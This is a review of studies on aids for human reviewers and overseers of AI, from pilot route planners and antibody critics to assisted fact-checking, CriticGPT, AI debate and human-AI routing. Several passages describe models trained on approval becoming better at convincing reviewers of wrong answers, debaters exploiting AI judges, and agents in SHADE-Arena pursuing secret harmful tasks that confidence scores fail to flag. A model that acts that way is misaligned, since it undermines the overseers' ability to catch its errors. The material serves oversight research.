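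The better evidence comes from the first flight and from what the pilots said aloud as they worked. On the way to Northbrook, the difference in routes was large and statistically significant (p < 0.004). Sketchers had to build the route one leg at a time, and north of the storm they had to choose between turning south at once, which took them close to it, and continuing east. When they zoomed in to decide, they saw how narrow the margin was and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most pilots who had a finished route from the computer looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. They had the same data, but nothing in their task led them to question the forecast.

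Layton and colleagues had not expected the difference on this flight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make people think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this prediction applied to the Northbrook storm. They admitted that, as designers, they had made the same mistake as the pilots who used the automatic version.

They also argued that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for the Cheyenne result. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either other group. Several of them worked out the better western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast on its last third. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically, treating it as a default that any alternative had to beat on every count. One pilot who did this said afterwards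 that the western route was preferable.

These pilots thought about their choice, but they applied a stricter test to the alternative than to the suggestion. A tool that listed the turbulence and the storm risk on both routes side by side would address that directly. A warning to think harder might help if people were accepting suggestions without thought.

Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. One pilot who sketched chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion, having picked each next point separately and never compared the two sides of the storm. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They proposed that the computer find the best route on each side of the storm and let the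 pilot choose between them, though they warned that pilots might then fail to consider anything else.

The fourth storm had no agreed answer. The northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving that way, and a third of the pilots preferred to go south. More pilots went north when the computer suggested it, though the difference was not significant. In a case like this, advice can change decisions without making them better or worse, and a score based on correct answers would not show that change.

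The same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith and colleagues (1997) concluded from both groups that a suggestion made early in someone's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. "Brittleness" is their word for a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard against such failures is to have a person make the final decision, but these experiments show that the system's early advice can weaken that safeguard.

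### Critique after the person's own attempt

If suggestions cause harm by coming early, the system could respond only after the user has proposed a decision. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hägglund, 1993) describes aids that work this way. They review the user's proposal, point out risks and indicate alternatives.

Smith's group tested this idea on the task of identifying a patient's antibodies against other people's red blood cells, which medical technologists must do before some transfusions. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells whose surface markers, called antigens, are known. If a cell with a certain antigen does not react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody, but this rule can fail when the antibody is too weak to cause a visible reaction. A wrong answer may lead the hospital to give the patient blood that their immune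 system attacks.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1990s paper by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, reports a pilot study with 32 certified technologists that compared two roles for a computer. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, technologists did the whole analysis, and the computer monitored each step and alerted them if it detected a mistake. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer did parts of the analysis for them.

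The comparison is useful because both designs provided machine expertise during the task, rather than a complete answer at the end, and differed in who did each step first. A technologist who has ruled out an antibody knows which reactions the conclusion rests on, while one who asked the computer to do it sees a list with some names crossed out and has to redo the step to discover that a weak reaction made the rule unsafe.

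A critic also has to be better than no aid. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) reported that technologists using the critiquing system made far fewer misdiagnoses on four test cases than a control group without decision support (p < 0.000005). *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), their fuller account, reports that technologists with the critic made no misdiagnoses on the cases the system could handle. On the one case partly beyond its competence, some still misdiagnosed, but fewer than in the control group.

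The critic helped even in cases beyond its competence. This is the most encouraging result for AI oversight, since status displays, commands and early suggestions all did harm in at least some cases where the machine was wrong. The critic checked the steps of the analysis as well as the answer, and good steps remain useful when the machine can't work out the answer. When its objection was mistaken, the person already had reasons for their own view.

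The system could detect mistakes as they happened because antibody identification has standard steps and the technologist marked each one on the screen. Code review has no such sequence, and the reviewer may enter nothing except "approve". A critic that waits for the approval loses most of this advantage, because it can't distinguish a reviewer who considered retries and dismissed them from one who never thought of them. To get the same benefit, a company would have to ask reviewers to record intermediate conclusions, such as which outside services the change affects and what happens if each replies late.

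Another risk is that reviewers may take a critic's silence as approval, much as some radiologists were less likely to call a lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. One test case beyond the system's competence is too few to show how often this would happen.

### The average over many experiments

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to test whether the pattern is general. They ranked each design by its degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes over later stages or does more at any one stage. At higher degrees of automation, people performed better and had a lower workload in routine operation, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when the automation failed. These losses were greatest when a design moved from analysing information to selecting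 an action, which is also the difference between Sarter and Schroeder's two displays.

This makes the choice partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of cases the aid gets right. Suppose a recommendation raises the person's success rate on those cases by G more than an information display would, and lowers it by L more on the cases the aid gets wrong. The recommendation does better on average when

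pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L).

In an invented example, people who receive a recommendation succeed on 95% of cases when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. For people with an information display, the rates are 90% and 60%. The recommendation's advantage when the aid is right (G) is 5 points, and its disadvantage when the aid is wrong (L) is 20, so the recommendation is the better choice if the aid is right more than 80% of the time, as many aids are. But if a failure on a case the aid gets wrong is ten times as harmful as a failure on a case it gets right, L counts tenfold and the threshold rises to about 98%. In the icing experiment, both displays helped when they were accurate. If they helped equally, G would be zero and the command display would not be justified at any reliability below 100%.

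Some researchers doubt that the trade-off holds generally. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained artificial situations to real operating environments. Real control rooms have colleagues, procedures and alarms, any of which may catch a failure that a lone volunteer in an experiment would miss. A reviewer working alone through a queue of code changes has fewer of these protections, and is probably closer to the volunteer's situation.

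In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested for complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. They drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

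The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when the AI is wrong. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly affect whether combinations succeeded.

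The standard is demanding because it compares each combination with the higher of two measured scores, and when the two are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck. An organisation also has to choose before it knows which will score higher. Still, a bias toward lucky scores would hardly explain a loss of half a standard deviation in the cases where the AI was ahead.

The meta-analysis offers limited evidence on whether AI should give verdicts or targeted help. In over 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and in decision experiments that input is usually the AI's own answer. The poor average therefore mostly reflects verdict assistance. It gives a reason to try something else, but it can't show that support for a particular step would do better.

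### Differences between these aids and an AI overseer's tools

The flight planner's one important weakness was that it relied on the forecast being correct, which pilots could easily learn. The critic of blood tests worked from a fixed body of rules. A language model that advises code reviewers can fail on retries in one review and on currency conversion in the next, so its users can't form such a simple rule about when to doubt it. This makes its verdicts harder to check than the flight planner's. But the model is also more useful than the older systems, because it can detect kinds of fault that its designers didn't anticipate, which they could not.

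The experimenters also decided when the aids would fail. Layton and colleagues selected the Cheyenne storm because the computer's suggestion there was poor, and that case made up a quarter of each pilot's work. Such experiments can measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but not how often suggestions are wrong in real use. For a new AI model reviewing its own successor's code, there may be no good estimate of p in the formula. People might also respond differently to an aid that fails once in a thousand cases, and long experience of good advice could well make them less watchful than pilots in a three-hour session.

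A larger difference is that nobody had trained these aids to please their users. The flight planner's bad route looked acceptable by accident. Wen and colleagues found that language models trained on human approval became better at convincing reviewers that wrong answers were right, so a bad suggestion from such a model may look acceptable because training favoured suggestions that looked acceptable. The losses in the older experiments are therefore more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. Information displays carry the same risk if the model chooses what to show. A status display is safer than a command only because the user can check it against something else, and a model that selects the evidence can leave out whatever would reveal its mistake.

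The people in these experiments were also doing a job themselves, while an overseer judges work that an AI has already done. The AI's output therefore acts as an early suggestion. The reviewer of the payment change sees the agent's solution before thinking about the problem, like the pilots whose screens opened with a route already drawn. Withholding the assistant's verdict doesn't remove that influence. A closer equivalent of sketching would be to give the reviewer the task before the solution and ask what must stay true when the processor is slow, though this would take more time. Another would be to show two versions of the change, one that saves the identifier early and one that saves it late, so that neither is the default.

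Accuracy may also be too narrow a measure of an aid's value. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that research on AI for clinicians has concentrated on trust, reliance and performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so has missed other ways it helps them. A reviewer who makes the same decisions in half the time with a tool has benefited, even if the two together are never more accurate than the better of them alone. But saving time is a poor reason to use a tool if its users stop noticing its failures, so a trial that measures time saved also has to include cases in which the tool is wrong.

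## Experiments with assisted raters of AI outputs

Since 2022, researchers have tested assistance on people whose only task is to judge AI-written text. That task is closer to oversight than planning a flight or identifying antibodies is. The most informative of these experiments is the fact-verification study by Jain and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. It compared nine ways of presenting an assistant's work and scored raters separately on the cases where the assistant was wrong.

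### People and an AI check the same sentences

Bridgers said the team chose fact-checking because false statements are already a safety problem, people find them hard to catch, and judging accuracy is less a matter of opinion than judging quality or style. Raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their majority vote set the reference label.

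The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explained what the evidence implied for each claim.
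5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs with that verdict. For example, if the assistant judged a sentence accurate in 20 of the 33 remaining runs, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

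The raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and the team had not selected them for skill at fact-checking. With web access but no assistant, they gave the right answer 75.1% of the time, while the AI alone scored 87.7%. Combining about five ratings per sentence by majority vote raised the human score to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

The AI was much weaker when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it scored only 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote scored 71.3%. This made routing worthwhile, and its effect on overall accuracy is easy to work out. The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280. It was therefore right on 1,513 of the other 1,638. The raters were right on 200 of the 280, so using their answers there and the AI's elsewhere gives

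(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

The improvement over the AI alone was 31 sentences, or 1.6 percentage points, and was statistically significant (p = 0.012). That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

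### Nine ways to present the assistant

Jain and colleagues tested AI assistance on the 280 hard sentences, even though the AI did worse on them than the people it would be helping. They used ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group had no assistance, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings for five of the groups.

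| What raters saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

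The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.

Quotations helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts improved raters' performance the most where the AI was right, by about 15 points, but overreliance lowered it by about 16 points where the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). Raters still overrelied on the AI when they were also shown its confidence, even though the display labelled that confidence as low on the sentences the AI got wrong and every version of the assistant carried a warning that it might be misleading. A verdict alone did less harm than one with reasons or a confidence score, and its harm was not statistically significant.

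Quotations can help even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because they let the rater judge the evidence without reading the AI's argument. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932. The AI finds a page saying that builders finished the bridge in late 1931 and that traffic first crossed it in March 1932, and concludes that the sentence is inaccurate. A rater who sees only the quotation can work out the right answer, but one who also reads a confident paragraph about 1931 may not. Status displays were safer than commands in the icing experiment for much the same reason.

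The study counted an assistant as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, and did not check separately whether the quotations were misleading. It therefore shows that raters can recover from bad reasoning about good evidence, but not how they would do with badly chosen evidence.

The evidence that quotations help overall is also weaker than the table suggests. The improvement over no assistance had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons, and at least one of them could easily reach that level by chance. Raters shown only quotations did not do significantly better overall than raters also shown reasoning and verdicts. The difference in how raters did when the AI was wrong is much stronger evidence.

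Compared with showing raters quotations alone, showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by 6.7 points where the AI was right (G) and lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong (L). By the break-even formula from the decision-support experiments, the reasoning and verdict therefore help only when the AI is right more than 19 / (6.7 + 19) = 74% of the time. But once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time, its own answer is more accurate than that of a rater who has seen its reasoning and verdict. If these rates held for other sentences, showing raters the verdict would be the best choice only when the AI was right between about 74% and 76% of the time. The rates would not hold exactly, because people also do better on easier sentences, but the calculation shows how narrow that range can be.

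Raters took longer per sentence with every version of the assistance than without it, and longest with search results alone. In a related experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still agreed with it when it was wrong. Laziness is therefore unlikely to fully explain overreliance.

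The results suggest that these raters had most trouble finding the relevant evidence, which belongs to the availability and looking stages of review. Selected quotations helped them, but a list of search results, in which they had to find the useful passage themselves, did not. However, the difference between the raters given quotations and those given search results was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not observe how people searched.

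### Practised raters

To see what assisted raters could add to routing, the team needed several ratings for each sentence. They repeated the quotation experiment with 264 people and allowed anyone from the earlier experiments to return. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237, which gives

(1,513 + 237) / 1,918 = 91.2%.

Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. Both figures exceed the AI's 87.7% and the 89.3% from routing to unaided raters, so the combination achieved complementarity.

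Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice, rather than the quotations, may explain some of the 37 extra correct answers. The unaided votes came from the first experiment, when the task was new to everyone, but many of the people who saw quotations had done it before.

A later wave of experiments with the same pool suggests how large that part is. By then, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing the hard sentences to them gave 90.3% overall, which implies their majority vote was right on about 219 of the 280. So roughly half of the 37 extra correct answers appeared without assistance, even though each sentence had fewer votes.

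In this later wave, quotations no longer helped. Routing to raters who saw them gave 90.5% accuracy, only about four more sentences correct than routing to unaided raters. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing with that display gave 88.9%, so the company would have done better leaving the raters unaided.

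Practised raters may have learned to find the evidence themselves, so help with searching no longer addressed a weakness. That would fit the case for bottleneck-targeted assistance, which implies that an aid stops working once its bottleneck is gone. But the weaker raters may also have left the pool, and the study can't separate the two effects. Either way, a company can't assume that an assistant tested once on new recruits will keep working.

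Routing itself improved on the AI alone in both waves, and Xu and colleagues have since studied human-AI combinations across a wider range of tasks. But routing only works if people are better than the AI on some cases and a confidence score can identify those cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a stronger model might leave raters far fewer than 280 such sentences.

### AI-written critiques

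A critique lists possible flaws in an output and leaves the reviewer to decide which are real and how much they matter. It mainly helps with looking and recognition, because it points to a place and names a problem there. The assistant can invent a flaw or miss one, and these errors affect reviewers differently.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI. People looked for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt or edit. In some of the summaries, a human writer had planted a flaw and tried to hide it.

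With the model's critiques, people listed about 50% more flaws, and they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so people were not simply accepting anything the model proposed. However, based on the published figures, invalid critiques still rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from about 0.62 to 0.96. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

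Saunders and colleagues also found that their models picked the better of two answers more accurately than their written critiques would suggest, and that larger models did not clearly close the gap. A model's verdict can therefore contain information that its critiques leave out. This is a reason to show reviewers the verdict, but they have no way to check one that rests on such information.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of programs. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that contractors ranked highly.

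CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers attributed the shortfall mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. So the contractors probably failed to look closely enough more often than they failed to recognise what they saw.

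The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique removed some of these comments. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's, because contractors deleted its comments more often than they added their own. Woods had doubted that people would be good at this kind of filtering. It seems to have worked moderately well here on invented bugs, but filtering can't catch bugs that the critic missed.

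OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the example using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers rechecked "flawless" examples without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but the 24% comes only from examples the critic had flagged, and nobody checked whether the critiques had persuaded reviewers of flaws that weren't there.

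In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code by hand, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that the researchers had written to cover every major issue and disguised as AI-generated. Developers given a review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned and might have overlooked others. The automated reviews did little to help them identify the most serious issues. They also saved no time, because developers had to check whether the comments were correct.

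In the payment example, a critic might post three correct comments about untidy error messages in other files. The reviewer would then read those files carefully and have less attention left for the moved database write. Critiques can therefore make the looking stage worse for any fault the critic misses. Neither of OpenAI's experiments measured how often this happened.

Critics have improved a great deal since. OpenAI has built a code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run the code, and uses it on every change its engineers propose. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer worked significantly better with access to the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines. That access matters for a fault like the double charge, which depends on a retry rule elsewhere in the code. More than 80% of developers'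 reactions to the reviewer were positive, but developers can react only to the comments it makes, so their approval doesn't show what it misses. Trębacz also named developers' overreliance on the reviewer as a new risk.

By November 2026, false alarms had become the larger problem on at least some tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers without human involvement. They accepted only about 1% of buggy programs but wrongly rejected 14 to 16% of correct ones, depending on whether they had to propose a fix as well as an explanation. If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, a reviewer that wrongly rejected 16% of correct programs would reject about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong.

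A person who works with such a critic has few problems left to find and mainly has to decide which of its complaints are justified. That task belongs to the judgement stage, and experience with the mammography software showed that it can go badly when most marks are false. An explanation at least gives the developer something to test, which a bare "reject" does not.

Another way to support judgement is to have an AI criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested the idea on people and reports support for its hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing one. This is plausible for the payment change. If the first critique is that a retry could charge the customer twice, and the second is that the service still saves the identifier, the reviewer only has to check whether it saves the identifier in time. But if the first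 critique doesn't mention retries, the second probably won't either.

### Debate before human judges

In a debate between AI systems, each system has a reason to expose its opponent's misleading claims. Like a critique of a critique, debate mostly supports judgement, though an opponent can also point out something the judge would have overlooked. Experiments usually compare debate with a persuasive form of verdict assistance, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct only half the time.

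In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources. Debate between two copies raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one copy as an adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

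*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on unfamiliar questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned an adviser, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy changed little with the adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

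Looking at who changed their minds explains more than the averages. The table gives the numbers implied by the published percentages. For Rahman and colleagues, it covers only the judges with mainstream views, each of whom judged several claims.

| Experiment | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
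| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as a single adviser did, but far fewer judges abandoned a right answer after a debate. A judge who is right and meets a wrong adviser hears only reasons to change their mind, whereas in a debate they also hear the case for their own answer. The pattern was weaker among sceptical judges, and the difference between debate and a single adviser was not significant for them.

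The adviser also left people overconfident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a session with the adviser, although accuracy did not improve. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The comparison favours debate because an adviser that is wrong half the time is unusually bad. The results of Rahman and colleagues imply that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79%, well above what they achieved with debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate. Supporters of debate can reply that oversight is meant for cases where nobody knows how often the AI is right, or where its training has rewarded it for defending wrong answers.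 That is a good reason to care about the worst case, but debate's advantage still depends on how unreliable the alternative is.

The gains are also modest in absolute terms. After a debate, the judges in the 2026 experiment still chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40% of the time. Their final score was not clearly higher than the adviser group's, because the debate group had started lower. No subject experts had checked the statements. Grouping judges in threes and weighting their votes by confidence was an easy improvement, raising accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate added nothing, so it seems better to collect their votes independently.

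Jain and colleagues' version of debate, the two opposing cases in their table, had no significant effect on how well raters did, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. It also did significantly worse overall than quotations (p = 0.003). They suggest this may be because they had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and because raters faced twice as much text as in the next longest version, which many may have ignored.

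The raters in that study could also search the web, while Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. When judges have no other source of facts, a debate gives them facts as well as arguments, and some of its benefit may come from the facts. Neither study in which debate helped had a group that received the sources without the arguments. Of the studies covered here, only the one by Jain and colleagues compared evidence with debate directly. Evidence did better, though the study used a weak form of debate.

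The largest uncertainty is what happens when debaters learn from the judge's decisions, which is the purpose of debate as a training method. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 were instructed to argue but not trained against these judges. Much recent work on debate training uses an AI judge instead of a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker model to score a stronger one's answers, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models on such scores. The latter reports less exploitation of the judge than in ordinary training with AI feedback, but predicts that debaters will still exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, for instance by limiting how much they can write.

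People may have different weaknesses from an AI judge, but Wen and colleagues have shown that training on human approval can produce more convincing wrong answers. In a debate, the honest side would receive the same training and might learn to expose such answers as quickly as its opponent learned to produce them. To find out, researchers would have to train debaters with human judges and track how often the judges abandoned a correct answer during training.

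## Giving the human only some cases or subtasks

The aids tested so far change what a reviewer sees about a case. A company can also use routing, which means choosing which cases reach its reviewers based on what it knows about their strengths. In subtask delegation, the AI splits one case into smaller questions and asks people mainly about the ones it is unsure of.

Jain and colleagues found that routing worked for fact-checking, because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well and people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. Two later projects led by Rishub Jain looked for the same effect on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues used 1,886 questions, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions and 416 raters. In both, people were right on many of the questions the AI got wrong,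 but routing made very little use of that advantage.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues count how often people and the AI fail on different cases. The opportunity is the share of cases where people are right and the AI is wrong, so using the human answer would correct an error. The risk is the share where people are wrong and the AI is right, so using the human answer would introduce one. The table shows both shares for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared with committees of three unassisted raters, whose most common answer counts as the human answer.

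| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI alone is right on 65.3% of cases and people alone on 62.5%. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either source had it, so

accuracy of a perfect router = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

A real router makes mistakes in both directions. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity it sends to people, minus the part of the risk it sends to people. Its choices on the other cases make no difference, because the person and the AI are either both right or both wrong.

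Suppose a router picks the right source equally often on both kinds of disagreement. With the figures above, it has to be right more than 15.5 / (12.7 + 15.5) = 55% of the time to beat the AI alone, and at 70% it gains about 4 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, the opportunity was 8.9% and the risk 27.9%, because their AI was far more accurate than their raters. A router would have to be right 76% of the time to break even there, and one that was right 70% of the time would lose about 2 points.

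The potential gain from giving people some cases also depends on how much their errors overlap with Sonnet's. If the errors were independent, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7% of cases. The actual figure is 9 points lower because people and AI tend to find the same questions hard. Even so, the raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate than the raters overall on the test questions.

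Some of these corrections are the kind we want from an overseer. One dataset contains tasks that a household robot should either carry out or refuse. In one group of these tasks, the raters correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. Other corrections seem to depend less on human insight. Of 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge, 1,141 had exactly one true option. When Sonnet marked several options true, the raters were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Telling Sonnet that there is usually one true option might correct many of those 96 errors without any raters.

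The 12.7% also comes from tasks that Shi and colleagues selected for being hard. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected one on finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. When an AI makes few errors, even good reviewers have little opportunity to improve on its answers.

Some of the deception labels may also be wrong. Both studies used SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which AI agents do ordinary office work and may also pursue a secret harmful task. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed the secret task, so a reviewer who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found one such transcript, in which the AI assistant correctly described the agent leaking data but the label implied that nothing was wrong. Some of the 21.9% opportunity on SHADE-Arena, the largest in the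 earlier study, may be due to noise in the labels.

### What routing gained

Xu and colleagues took questions from nine sources, including science exams, factual lookups, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They set aside one source on which it scored 98.3%, used 40% of the remaining questions to choose confidence thresholds, and tested the routers on the other 952.

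The AI alone scored 68.9%, people 49.9% and the best router 69.3%. The router's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, but the router sent only nine of those to people, and it must have lost about five correct AI answers elsewhere. The researchers estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small. That is barely above the 5% false positive rate of the usual significance test, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from no effect.

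Shi and colleagues tried many more routers. They measured the AI's confidence in four ways, such as asking the model directly or checking how often five sampled answers agreed. They tested several routing rules, including one that took whichever answer had the higher confidence and one that sent a case to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. This average makes the routers look better than they should, because the rule for each combination was picked by its test results. But the comparison is also strict, because it uses whichever source did better on each dataset, which an organisation wouldn't know in advance.

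Some routers helped when the researchers pooled the test questions. Routing between Sonnet and unassisted raters beat Sonnet's 67.0% by 0.9 points, which was statistically significant, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Routing between Gemini and raters with subtask delegation beat Gemini by 1.3 points, but those raters did slightly better without routing.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

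Researchers often try to improve a model's confidence scores by calibrating them, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They fit a curve on past cases that converts the model's confidence into its observed accuracy. Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful for deciding which cases to send to a human. A model that is right on 70% of questions and has 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

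A router depends on discrimination, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Shi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. The human measure of confidence, agreement among the three raters, scored 0.64. Calibration can't do much to improve these scores, because the calibration curve changes the confidence values but keeps their order.

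The AI's confidence was useless for deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing or adjusting it. The best scored about 0.8 on their full benchmark, but all of them fell to about 0.5 on the deception tasks. On SHADE-Arena, the AI was right only 59.4% of the time but remained highly confident. Likewise, if the AI confidently answered "Accept" on the payment change, the change would never reach the payments engineer who would have thought of retries.

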